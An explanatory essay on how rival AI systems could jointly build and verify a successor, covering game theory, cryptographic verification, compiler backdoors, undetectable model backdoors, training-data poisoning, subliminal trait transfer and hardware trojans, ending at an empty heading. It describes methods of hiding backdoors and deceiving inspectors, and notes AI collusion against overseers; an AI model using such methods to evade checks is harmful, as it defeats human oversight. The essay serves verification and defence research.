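# How rival AI systems could jointly build a successor that each can verify

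## Why two rivals would build a third agent

Joint construction is a proposed way for two AI systems that do not trust each other to make a binding agreement. The rivals would design a third agent, their successor, together, watch each other while they build it, check that it will carry out the instructions they agreed on, and then give it the resources that the agreement concerns. If the handover is complete, neither rival has the means to break the agreement. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, described the idea on a mailing list in 2008, and people have since discussed it mainly on internet forums. Nobody has built such a successor. The evidence on whether anyone could comes from game theory, cryptography, computer security and weapons inspections under arms-control treaties.

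### A deal that both sides would break

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, claim the same resources (data centres, factories, energy supplies). They can divide the resources by agreement, or fight over them and destroy some. The table shows what each system gets, in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps the deal | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 90 |
| **A fights** | A 90, B 0 | A 35, B 35 |

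If one side keeps the deal and the other betrays it by fighting, the betrayer gets 90 and the victim gets nothing. Game theorists call any game with this ordering of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not make keeping the deal the better choice. If A thinks B will keep the deal with probability p, A expects 50p from keeping it and 90p + 35(1 − p) = 35 + 55p from fighting. Fighting is better by 35 + 5p, so A should fight whether it is certain that B will betray it (p = 0) or certain that B will keep the deal (p = 1). The same reasoning applies to B, so both fight and get 35 each, 15 less than if both had kept the deal.

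The rivals lack a commitment, meaning an arrangement that makes a promised act certain or likely even if the promiser later prefers to break the promise. Human societies have several. A court that fined every betrayer more than 40 units would bring the reward for betrayal below 50; if it caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed 80. Each side could instead lodge a deposit of that size with a neutral party. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that cooperation can also be an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) when the same players repeat the game without end. But a rival with 0 units left after the first betrayal may be unable to retaliate. Courts and deposits, in turn, require a third party that is stronger than the rivals, or at least out of their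 reach, and two AI systems that together command most of the resources in dispute may not find one.

### What readable source code would buy

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the rules of such games in a way that suits software. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input and then picks a move. Tennenholtz called an equilibrium of this larger game a program equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, cites forerunners of this setting by McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988).

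The simplest useful program, which later authors call CliqueBot, compares the opponent's text with its own. If the two are identical, character for character, it keeps the deal; otherwise it fights. Suppose that A and B both submit it. The texts match, both programs keep the deal, and each side gets 50. Now let B swap in some other program, however ingenious. A's program finds a mismatch and fights, so B gets 35 if its new program fights back and 0 if it doesn't. B loses at least 15 by the switch, and the same holds for A, which makes the pair an equilibrium with peace as its outcome. It works in a single round and without a court. (Mutual fighting remains an equilibrium as well. If both programs fight whatever they read, neither side gains by changing its own.)

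Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that some program equilibrium achieves any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. In the table above, that lowest payoff is 35. If the programs can share a coin flip, they could sustain the even split, or a lopsided arrangement that gives 90–0 with a probability just under 0.3 and 50–50 otherwise, so that A averages nearly 62 and B slightly more than 35. So readable code can enforce a bargain, but it doesn't determine which bargain the two sides reach.

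The identity test is also brittle. Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that one extra space in either program ruins the match, and so does writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" when the other author wrote the same rule the other way round. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on one text, but those who write complicated programs separately can't count on their programs matching.

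Researchers have since devised programs that respond to an opponent's behaviour instead of the exact text of its code. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate once the permitted proof length is large enough, even though it looks circular for each to need a proof that the other will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since rebuilt the framework in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played such games by submitting strategies as Python code, and some of these strategies parsed the opponent's program and adapted to it.

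### The code on display and the code that runs

All of these results depend on a referee who collects the programs, gives each one the true text of the other, and runs exactly those texts. Two rivals have no referee, so B can display a copy of CliqueBot and run something else. A's program reads only the display, so it keeps the deal while B takes 90.

Duclaux and colleagues have a model in which this failure takes a mathematical form. A program in their model does not receive the opponent's text. It receives a belief, that is, a probability distribution over the programs that the opponent may have submitted, and a function that they call a transparency map fixes which belief each possible program gives rise to. If the map turns every program into a certain and correct belief, the model reduces to Tennenholtz's game. If it turns every program into the same belief, nothing about the opponent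 gets through, and the players are back in the plain table, where fighting wins. An undetectable swap is the case in which the honest program and the dishonest one give rise to the same belief. A's program has to respond to both alike, so B gains 40 by cheating. Between the extremes, their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma found that greater transparency increased the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain, and also the cooperation that a simulated process of evolutionary selection arrived at. (Their own worry runs the other way. They study AI systems that might collude against the people who oversee them, and for that purpose cooperation is the bad outcome.)

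To find out what B really runs, A could attach measuring equipment to B's processors, copy out the memory, and reconstruct the program from the copy. But B supplies the processors, so it could put a device between the equipment and the real memory, present a processor that does none of its actual thinking, or replace the memory's contents once A has left. Logs that A can audit may show that a certain program ran, but not that no other program ran beside it. The task is harder still if B is spread over many data centres. B also has a reason to refuse, since a rival that can read its working mind can steal from it.

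### Where joint construction came from

Dai (2008) compared cooperation between AIs to cooperation between companies in *trade or merge?*, a message sent to the SL4 mailing list on 16 July. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging reduces these problems but brings agency costs, the permanent expense of making managers serve the owners' interests. Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice but could merge without the agency costs. They could create a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. Each AI would have to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed function, so neither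 would need to inspect a machine that already exists.

Dai added that this seemed much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. The proposal depends on that claim, but Dai's message doesn't argue for it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single one. Minds that could modify themselves but not merge might instead adopt a common utility function, with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai saw that this process could stall when only two such groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party, and two rival AI systems start in that position.

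Tim Freeman, who also took part in the SL4 discussions, proposed a physical procedure with a narrower purpose. It would let one agent prove its source code to another.

1. A and B set up a manufacturing process that both of them monitor.
2. Both watch the process produce a new agent, A′, that runs the source code S.
3. A shuts down and gives all of its resources to A′.

B then has reason to believe that its counterpart runs S, because it watched S being installed. Dai later returned to the procedure on the forum LessWrong, where Dai's posts begin in 2009 according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, changing only the last step. In this version, B also shuts down and gives its resources to the same A′, and S is a decision procedure the two have agreed on by bargaining. Dai called the technology this requires "secure joint construction".

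The LessWrong version also replaced the weighted average with cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory that assumes agreements are binding. Dai's reason was that only a cooperative solution gives each AI enough incentive to merge. With the payoffs above, a successor that maximised the sum of the two payoffs would rate a 70–30 split of the 100 units as highly as an even one, but B has no reason to accept 30 when it can get 35 by fighting.

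In Dai's toy version, each player sends a string of text to a construction service. The service builds one machine for each distinct string, with the string as its program, and each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine. In equilibrium, both players send the same program and both transfer. The program keeps the deal if both players have done this and fights otherwise. If B sends a different string, A's machine detects that B has not joined and fights, leaving B with at most 35 instead of 50. CliqueBot relies on the same logic, and Dai conjectured that secure merger and mutual knowledge of source code make the same agreements possible. Other forum members worked out a proof for two-player games, provided the merging players may specify a joint lottery over outcomes.

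Merger does have one practical advantage over two separate rebuilds, in which one side would have to go first. A shared successor can include a fallback clause that leaves neither side worse off for transferring its resources. But the toy version still needs a referee, and the construction service fills that role. When a reader objected that such a rebuild would be costly, and perhaps infeasible for machines far apart, Dai agreed and said the post assumed that the necessary technology exists.

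### Whether the successor is the same problem again

A participant in a later LessWrong discussion asked why A, if it could not trust B, should trust a machine that B helped to build, and held that the proposal only makes deception somewhat harder. The proposal replaces promises with code as the evidence of good faith, but code can be deceptive too. B might also secretly build a second successor that serves only B, or it might not shut down. The same critic doubted that A could ever be sure of another agent's motives without simulating it in full, which would take far more computing power than that agent has. If the rivals are roughly equal in strength, neither has that much more computing power than the other.

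Two rivals might build a third agent so that neither controls the place of inspection. When A inspects B's machines, B owns the building, chose the parts and knows where to hide things, but B also risks being spied on. When the two build something new on neutral ground, both can see it equally well and have equally little control over the surroundings. Neither has to let the other inspect it, and they need to reveal only the technology they use to check the work.

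This reply answers much of the objection. Inspectors of an existing AI have to work out from the finished system what years of training and modification put there, whereas builders of a new one can track each component from the moment it arrives. They can also choose a design that is easier to check, even if it is less capable, and then A may not need to simulate a system as capable as itself. But the components come from factories, and someone may have altered them before they reached neutral ground. A also cannot tell from anything it sees at the building site whether B has kept a copy of itself elsewhere. The critic is right on those two points, and the rivals need other evidence to address them.

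The defender also compared the successor to the United Nations, which rival states founded, pay for and watch closely. The critic answered that the UN can't enforce anything, which seems fair, since the member states kept their armies. A successor is worth 50 to each side only if the original agents have really given up the means to fight.

### What the rivals would have to prove

Before A hands over its resources it needs good evidence for five claims, and B needs the same evidence.

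- The instructions are right: the text that both sides approved leads to the division they agreed on, including in circumstances that they did not discuss.
- The successor runs that software and no other.
- The hardware is honest. Its circuits do what the design specifies and contain no hidden function that one side could trigger.
- Nobody can change the software, the instructions or the hardware after the inspection.
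- Neither rival has a hidden copy, which means an undeclared instance of itself, or undeclared computing power on which one could run.

The payoffs give a rough idea of how good the evidence has to be. Suppose the handover is worth 50 to A if all five claims are true and 0 if any is false, for instance because the successor secretly serves B. Refusing leads to open conflict, which is worth 35 to A. If h is the probability that all five claims are true, A should hand over only when 50h is greater than 35, so h has to exceed 0.7. If the claims were independent and equally doubtful, A would have to be a little over 93 per cent confident of each, because 0.93 to the fifth power is about 0.7. Real failures would probably not be independent (one corrupt chip factory could falsify several claims at once), so the 93 per cent figure is only a guide.

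The threshold also depends on how destructive a war would be. If fighting left each side with 45, h would have to exceed 0.9; if it left each with 10, h would only have to exceed 0.2. Rivals who expect a ruinous war can therefore accept a successor they have checked rather badly.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Much of the checking would rest on a few standard cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. Two rivals who have agreed on a program of several million lines can therefore check that they have the same program by comparing one short string. The hash of the software loaded on a machine is called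 that machine's measurement. Sensitivity to small changes makes CliqueBot brittle, but it is useful here because the rivals have agreed on an exact text in advance and want to detect even an extra space. A matching hash shows that the program is the same one, but it is not evidence that the program is safe.

Public-key cryptography uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. Calculating the private key from the public one is not feasible. To sign a file, the owner computes its hash and combines it with the private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly that file, but the file's contents may still be false, and the key may have been stolen. If B has copied the private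 key out of a device, B can sign anything in the device's name, and A cannot tell the difference.

A public key is only a number, so anyone checking a signature also has to know whose key it is. A certificate states that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device, and an issuer signs it with its own key. The issuer's key may need a certificate too. The chain ends at a root key, which the checker accepts without a further signature.

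Ordinary software distribution already relies on these tools. The security blog Educated Guesswork traces a program from the developer to the user. An engineer or an automated service builds it, the vendor puts it on a website that a cloud company probably hosts, and a content distribution network such as Cloudflare delivers copies, so several third parties could corrupt the code. A signature lets the user check that the file received is the one the developer signed, but the user still has to trust the developer. A and B trust no single signer, and neither would accept a root key that the other controls. Each could, however, insist that the successor load only software that both have signed.

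Some piece of equipment still has to compute the hash, hold the private key and check the signatures. A second component could test the first, but then something would have to test the second. This chain ends at the root of trust, the part of a device that everyone has to assume works correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. Other assurances depend on it, including attestation, a signed statement by a device about which software it is running. In a phone or laptop, the root of trust is typically a little permanent code and a key that the manufacturer put into the chip, and the customer trusts the manufacturer for both. A and B have no manufacturer they both trust, so they would have to make the root of trust, too, where each can watch the other.

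## Agreeing on the instructions and checking the software

Before A and B sign any software, they have to decide what it should do. One option is a fixed treaty, a list of rules such as "these data centres work for A, those work for B, and the successor stops anyone who tries to take them". The other is a merged goal, a single utility function that combines A's and B's, which the successor pursues in whatever way it judges best.

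A treaty is easier to check than a merged goal, because A and B can go through it clause by clause and a fairly simple program could carry it out. But a treaty has gaps. One that divides the 100 units existing today doesn't settle who owns a factory that the successor builds next year, or whether A owes B anything if a flood destroys only B's half. A merged goal covers even situations that nobody foresaw, but only if the successor is intelligent enough to work out what the goal requires, and both rivals have to rely on its judgement. To merge their goals, the rivals must also state their aims as numbers, and they have reasons to lie. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a player may exaggerate what it could get without a deal, so that the other offers it more weight. A trained system may not even have a written utility function to contribute.

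### A merger that needs a coin toss

Dai's original proposal was a merged goal, a weighted average of the two utility functions. Less than two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described a case in which it fails. Two rational AIs may refuse to merge into any rational agent and yet both be willing to merge into one that standard decision theory calls irrational. (Standard decision theory tells an agent to pick the act with the highest expected utility.)

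One AI in the example wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or by each converting half of the universe.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Dai's, that a successor with all the resources could reach the paperclip target with probability 0.95 or the staple target with probability 0.94, while war would give each AI a 0.3 chance. A successor that maximises the sum of the two utilities would always make paperclips, because 0.95 is higher than 0.94. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. If the successor instead tossed a fair coin and pursued the winner's target, the paperclip AI would have a 0.475 chance and the staple AI a 0.47 chance, and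 both would prefer that to war. But the successor would not toss the coin, because the toss has an expected total utility of only 0.945, below the 0.95 from making paperclips. In standard decision theory a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, so it can never beat the best of them.

Changing the weights doesn't fix this. A and B could adjust them until the two projects tie, but then the successor would have no more reason to toss the coin than to start making paperclips. Any new information about either probability would also break the tie.

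They can instead write the toss into the instructions as a treaty clause requiring the successor to toss once and then pursue the winner's target. After the toss, the successor behaves like any ordinary maximiser. The toss must come after the handover, since a rival that had already lost would have no reason to hand anything over.

### Rivals who expect different things

Dai gives a second example, about differing beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe, and each attempt at its combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. On its own, each AI would try its guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 0.45 and expect 1.35 from trying it. That is less than 2, so it would try neither guess, and the AIs would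 do better not to merge.

Critch worked out in general what a jointly built machine must do when its builders disagree about the facts. The requirement is that its policy be Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy would be better for both builders, each judging by its own beliefs. Critch proved that a policy meets this condition exactly when, for some starting weights w_A and w_B, the machine always chooses the action that maximises

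w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[U_A] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[U_B].

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, P_A(o) is the probability that A's beliefs assigned to those observations (taking the machine's own actions as given), and E_A[U_A] is the utility that A would expect from the action. The machine therefore judges each builder's interests by that builder's own beliefs. In the safe example, it would try both combinations and give the contents to whichever AI guessed right. The formula also gives more weight over time to the builder whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

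In Critch's example of the shift, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. With a fixed weight r on Alice's utility, giving her everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and splitting scores 20. Any r between one third and two thirds therefore produces a split, and each gets 20. With shifting weights, Alice and Bob start equal. If the cake looks red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, which leaves her with 90 per cent of the total, so she gets the whole cake. If it looks green, Bob gets it. Beforehand each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and Critch proves that no fixed weight can give both of them that much.

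The arrangement is a bet that compounds with each observation. If A assigned probability 0.6 to each of ten independent observations and B assigned 0.4, A's weight would grow to about 58 times B's. B would have agreed to this in advance because it expected to win. Critch's theorem also assumes that each player knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If B suspects that A has private information, B should be wary of the bet. A Pareto optimal deal may also be unacceptable to B, since a policy that serves A alone can be Pareto optimal. B would still insist on at least the 35 it can get by fighting.

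These results favour a treaty for rivals whose main difficulty is checking. A treaty can include a coin toss or a bet as an explicit clause with a limit on the stakes, which both sides can read before they sign.

### From the agreed text to a running program

Suppose A and B now have a program that carries out their treaty. They commit to its source code, the text that programmers write and read, by exchanging hashes. But a processor can't run source code, so a compiler, which is itself a program, first has to translate it into machine code. A matching hash of the source is no evidence about the machine code.

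So each side compiles the source on its own computers and compares the hash of the result with the other's. Engineers call a build reproducible if the same source and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ for innocent reasons. The compiler may write the date or a folder name into the output, or process files in whatever order the disk supplies them. Engineers have to remove all these differences, because A can't tell an innocent difference from a malicious one. Then B can't slip extra code into its build without changing the hash.

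Matching hashes don't protect A and B if both used the same corrupt compiler. Ken Thompson described such a compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. Most compilers are written in the language they translate, so an older copy of the compiler translates the source of the new one. When the corrupt compiler compiles a compiler, it makes the new one do both of these things too. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the source, and everyone who compiles the clean source with the corrupt copy still gets another corrupt copy. If A and B both started from such a compiler, their builds of the successor would contain the same backdoor and their hashes would agree.

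David A. Wheeler described a test for this attack, called diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and proved it correct in a 2009 dissertation. The test needs a second compiler of independent origin, which may be slow and crude. The suspect compiler is a program C, which supposedly came from compiling the clean source S with C itself.

1. Compile S with C and confirm that the result is identical to C.
2. Compile S with the independent compiler T. The result, C1, won't match C bit for bit, because T translates in its own style, but it should do what S prescribes.
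3. Compile S again, this time with C1. Call the result C2.
4. Compare C2 with C.

If C is clean, then C and C1 are both translations of S and behave the same way. They therefore produce identical output when they compile S, so C2 equals C. If C contains Thompson's trap, C1 and C2 are still clean because T does not insert the trap, so C2 differs from C. Wheeler applied the test to real compilers, including GCC's large C compiler, and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, where it detected the corruption.

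The test works only if T translates S correctly and contains no matching trap, compilation gives the same output each time, and the computers and comparison program work as intended. Somebody also has to read S, because the test only shows that C corresponds to S, and S might contain an openly written backdoor. The condition on T suits rivals because A and B can each write their own T and avoid relying on anyone else's compiler, although both may still run the test on processors from the same factory.

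### What a proof covers

At this point A and B know that the machine code matches the text, but not that the text does what they want in every case. A formal proof can establish this, within limits, even for a program that may meet more situations than anyone could test. The proof is a computer file that derives a theorem about the program from agreed rules of logic, one step at a time, and a short checking program confirms each step.

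The theorem has to define "safe". *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay on how agents that distrust each other could exchange software, distinguishes several kinds of specification. Functional correctness fixes exactly what the program computes, and usually takes the most work. Isolation only guarantees that a component doesn't interfere with others, for example by writing to their memory. Side-channel security means that secrets don't leak through physical effects, such as how long a calculation takes. A program can satisfy one specification and violate another. For example, a successor that divides resources correctly might still leak a secret key through its timing.

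Compilers raise a problem for proofs too, since a theorem about source code may not hold for the machine code if the compiler introduces an error. The essay describes two remedies. Engineers can prove the compiler correct, as they have for CompCert. Or the compiler can translate the proof along with the program, so that the recipient can check a proof about the machine code without trusting the compiler. Rivals should prefer the second remedy because it requires less trust.

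Even a valid proof may not guarantee what A and B intended. Suppose they prove that the successor "never assigns either side more than 50 of the 100 units in the register". If B designed the register to leave out new factories, the proof is valid but A still loses. The proof also assumes that the processor follows its published instruction manual, and a hidden change to the chip could make that assumption false.

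### Weights instead of source code

All of this assumes that somebody wrote down the successor's behaviour. Current AI systems are mostly neural networks, in which a short program combines the input with billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system behaves. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them slightly after each batch of examples. A and B can hash the finished weights to confirm that they hold the same network, but they can't work out its intentions from the weights.

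Joey Marcellino, a LessWrong user, objected to the whole idea of AIs proving things about each other's source code, because the proofs may be computationally infeasible if the "source code" is a neural network. A reader replied that it was unclear whether superintelligences would still be such networks after a long period of rapid self-improvement. Either way, A and B can choose the successor's form. They could write the treaty in ordinary code, prove that code correct, and use a neural network only to advise it. The proved code would block any transfer that broke a written rule, but it would miss a breach that no rule describes, such as a factory design that slightly favours B. A would therefore still want to know what is in the network.

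### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a program for approving loans. The company could later sell customers a tiny change to their application, such as different last digits in the amount, that gets any loan approved. The paper proves that the bank may have no feasible way to detect the backdoor.

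One theorem concerns a bank that can only feed in applications and look at the answers. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but nearly all of cryptography depends on it. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The check can be added to a classifier trained by any method. But a bank that could inspect the weights might notice it.

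Another theorem covers a bank that sees all the weights and all the training data. It applies to a particular small network, which classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)).

An honest trainer draws the numbers g_i at random, then learns the w_i from data. The dishonest trainer does the same but draws the g_i from a special distribution that contains a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody can tell these draws from honest ones in polynomial time, provided that certain problems about lattices are hard in the worst case. Polynomial time is a running time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, and lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already rely on the hardness of problems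 in this family for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. More computing power would not help A much unless A had found a way to break those codes.

The trainer cheats only in the random draws. This is a problem for rivals because B could show A the exact program and data, prove that it ran the program on that data, and still keep a key.

The second theorem is about a network with a single hidden layer, which is far simpler than any system that could run an economy. Engineers normally train large networks for many more steps after the random start, and it is an open question whether this sort of backdoor can survive that. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors in general. The same paper shows how to rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it. A would at least notice this, since its training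 would have no effect. The paper also analyses a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. This stops triggers much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

### How little poisoned data it takes

B could plant a backdoor without controlling the training if it can contribute to the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much bad data it takes to give a language model a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

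The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model. In those tests the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

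If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set contains roughly 155 million documents, of which one in 620,000 is poisoned. A would have to read about 1.9 million at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one. An AI might read the whole set. The gibberish documents would then be easy to spot, but a competent saboteur would write something less conspicuous.

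Souly and colleagues chose a harmless behaviour because it is easy to measure, and they did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that shape a model's conduct. In a related experiment, more than 1,700 further training steps on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been added. The number of poisoned documents needed will therefore not always be 250. But the experiments undermine the hope that enough honest data will dilute B's contribution until it has no effect.

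### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reviewers could read every document and still miss harmful content that had no visible form. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

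Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model, fine-tuned with a line introducing it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers when the same line was present, and in 0.9 per cent when the line named a different model. They conclude that the channel is unstable. That instability might help a saboteur, because tests that lack a certain opening line would miss a trait that appears only after it.

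*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation. Feng's team tuned the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) separately for every setting and trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student trained on all its weights named the cat 3 per cent of the time, and the student with the smallest LoRA add-on did so 87 per cent of the time. Nief's team had also found no effect from training all the weights, but reported that the smallest add-ons pass on the preference weakly or not at all. Feng's team presents its tuned result as a correction. The effect grew with the number of different examples, and fully trained students picked up the preference too once they had orders of magnitude more data. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found stronger transfer with more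 teacher data, in models that process images. A successor would probably train on a lot of data, so A can't dismiss the effect as a quirk of small add-ons.

The best protection may be to use different base models for teacher and student. Cloud's team reported that the number lists work only when both start from the same base model, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different ones. A variant called phantom transfer crosses between models more readily. Its teacher answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that alludes to the teacher's preference. Feng's team sides with researchers who think that faint traces of meaning get past the filter. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) starts from the observation that no filter tested so far reliably removes or detects such a bias. Its method compares the filtered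 answers with clean ones and looks for the topic they lean towards. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when Jürß and Liò knew which model had served as teacher, and 0.46 when they didn't. B would presumably not say which model it had used, so the lower score is the more relevant one.

A and B could therefore agree to start the successor from fresh random weights and exclude all text that either of them wrote, though they would lose much of their best material. Public text could also be tampered with. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia.

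### Joint seeds and replayed training

If both sides together drew the random values used in training, neither could carry out the attack in Goldwasser's second theorem. Computers expand a short random number, the seed, into all of these values, so the two sides only need to draw the seed together. They can do this even if they distrust each other.

1. A picks a long random number a and publishes its hash.
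2. B picks a random number b and publishes b itself.
3. A reveals a, and B checks it against the hash.
4. Both combine a and b bit by bit: a bit of the seed is 1 where a and b differ, and 0 where they agree.

The hash stops A from changing its number after it has seen b, and B has to choose b without knowing a, so the seed is random if either of them was honest. A learns the seed first and can quit the exchange if it dislikes the result, but B would see this. A few fresh draws would hardly help A anyway, because the backdoor requires draws made around a secret key, and honest draws have practically no chance of fitting one. Quitting would be a serious problem in the toss between paperclips and staples, since it would let the loser escape the result. There, each side could load its sealed number and its resources into the successor, so that nobody would know the result until the handover was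 complete.

Once the seed, the data and the training program are fixed, training becomes another reproducible build. A and B can each run it in full and compare the hashes of the final weights. This doubles the computation and requires exact repetition, which is difficult. Processors round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and chips that work in parallel don't always add in the same order. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. If they accept small differences instead, tampering could go undetected when its effects fall within the allowed range.

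It is cheaper for one side to train, save the weights at regular intervals and publish their hashes as it goes. The other side then picks some intervals at random and repeats only those. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and A repeats 100. If B interfered in 50 of them, A has better than a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. If B needed only a single interval, the chance is 10 per cent. (Cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly could eventually replace the repetition, but they make the trainer do far more work than the training alone.)

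Replaying the training shows that the weights came from the agreed procedure, but it doesn't reveal a poisoned document in the agreed data, because the replay uses the same document. Goldwasser and colleagues add that verified training suits a customer who lacks only computing power. If B also supplies the expertise, and so designs the data and the training program, A would be confirming only that B had carried out B's own plan.

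### When one rival is more capable than the other

That last case would arise whenever B is the better engineer. A might then face a design it could not have produced and doesn't fully understand. Analysing the finished program from scratch won't work in general, because no algorithm can decide most questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

A doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program, though. It can require proof-carrying code, which means that B delivers the software with a formal proof that it meets A's requirements. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* stresses that finding a proof may take great ingenuity, while checking one only means confirming that each step applied a permitted rule. B finds the proof, and A verifies it with a checker that A wrote itself. If B can't supply a proof, A rejects the design, however good it may be.

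Interactive proofs extend what a weak checker can verify. For example, a colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that one of two balls is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who can see a difference will always answer correctly. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the colour-blind person can therefore be confident that the balls differ without being able to see the difference. Complexity theorists have proved that a checker with modest computing power can use interactive proofs to verify answers to problems far beyond its own ability to solve, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and tries to deceive it.

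Both methods need an exact statement to prove, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory". A statement like "this network will treat A fairly" is too vague. A cleverer B would therefore focus its effort on the specification, where a deliberate omission, such as the unregistered factories, could look like an oversight. So the weaker side should write the specification itself, or at least refuse any clause that it can't restate in its own terms.

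A can also insist on a simpler successor that it fully understands. If this design managed the resources less well and yielded 45 to each side instead of 50, A would need to be at least 78 per cent confident in it, rather than 70 per cent, to prefer it to a conflict worth 35. A should choose it over the more complex design whenever its confidence in the simpler one is more than about 11 per cent higher in relative terms, such as 90 per cent against 80 per cent.

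## Making hardware that neither side has secretly altered

A program that has been proved correct can still give wrong results or leak its keys if B has changed the processor to behave differently in one circumstance that only B knows about. A malicious change like this, hidden in a chip during its design or manufacture, is called a hardware trojan. In 2008, Samuel King and colleagues built a processor containing a trojan that let an attacker take complete control of the machine by sending it a single specially written network message.

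### Where someone can alter a chip

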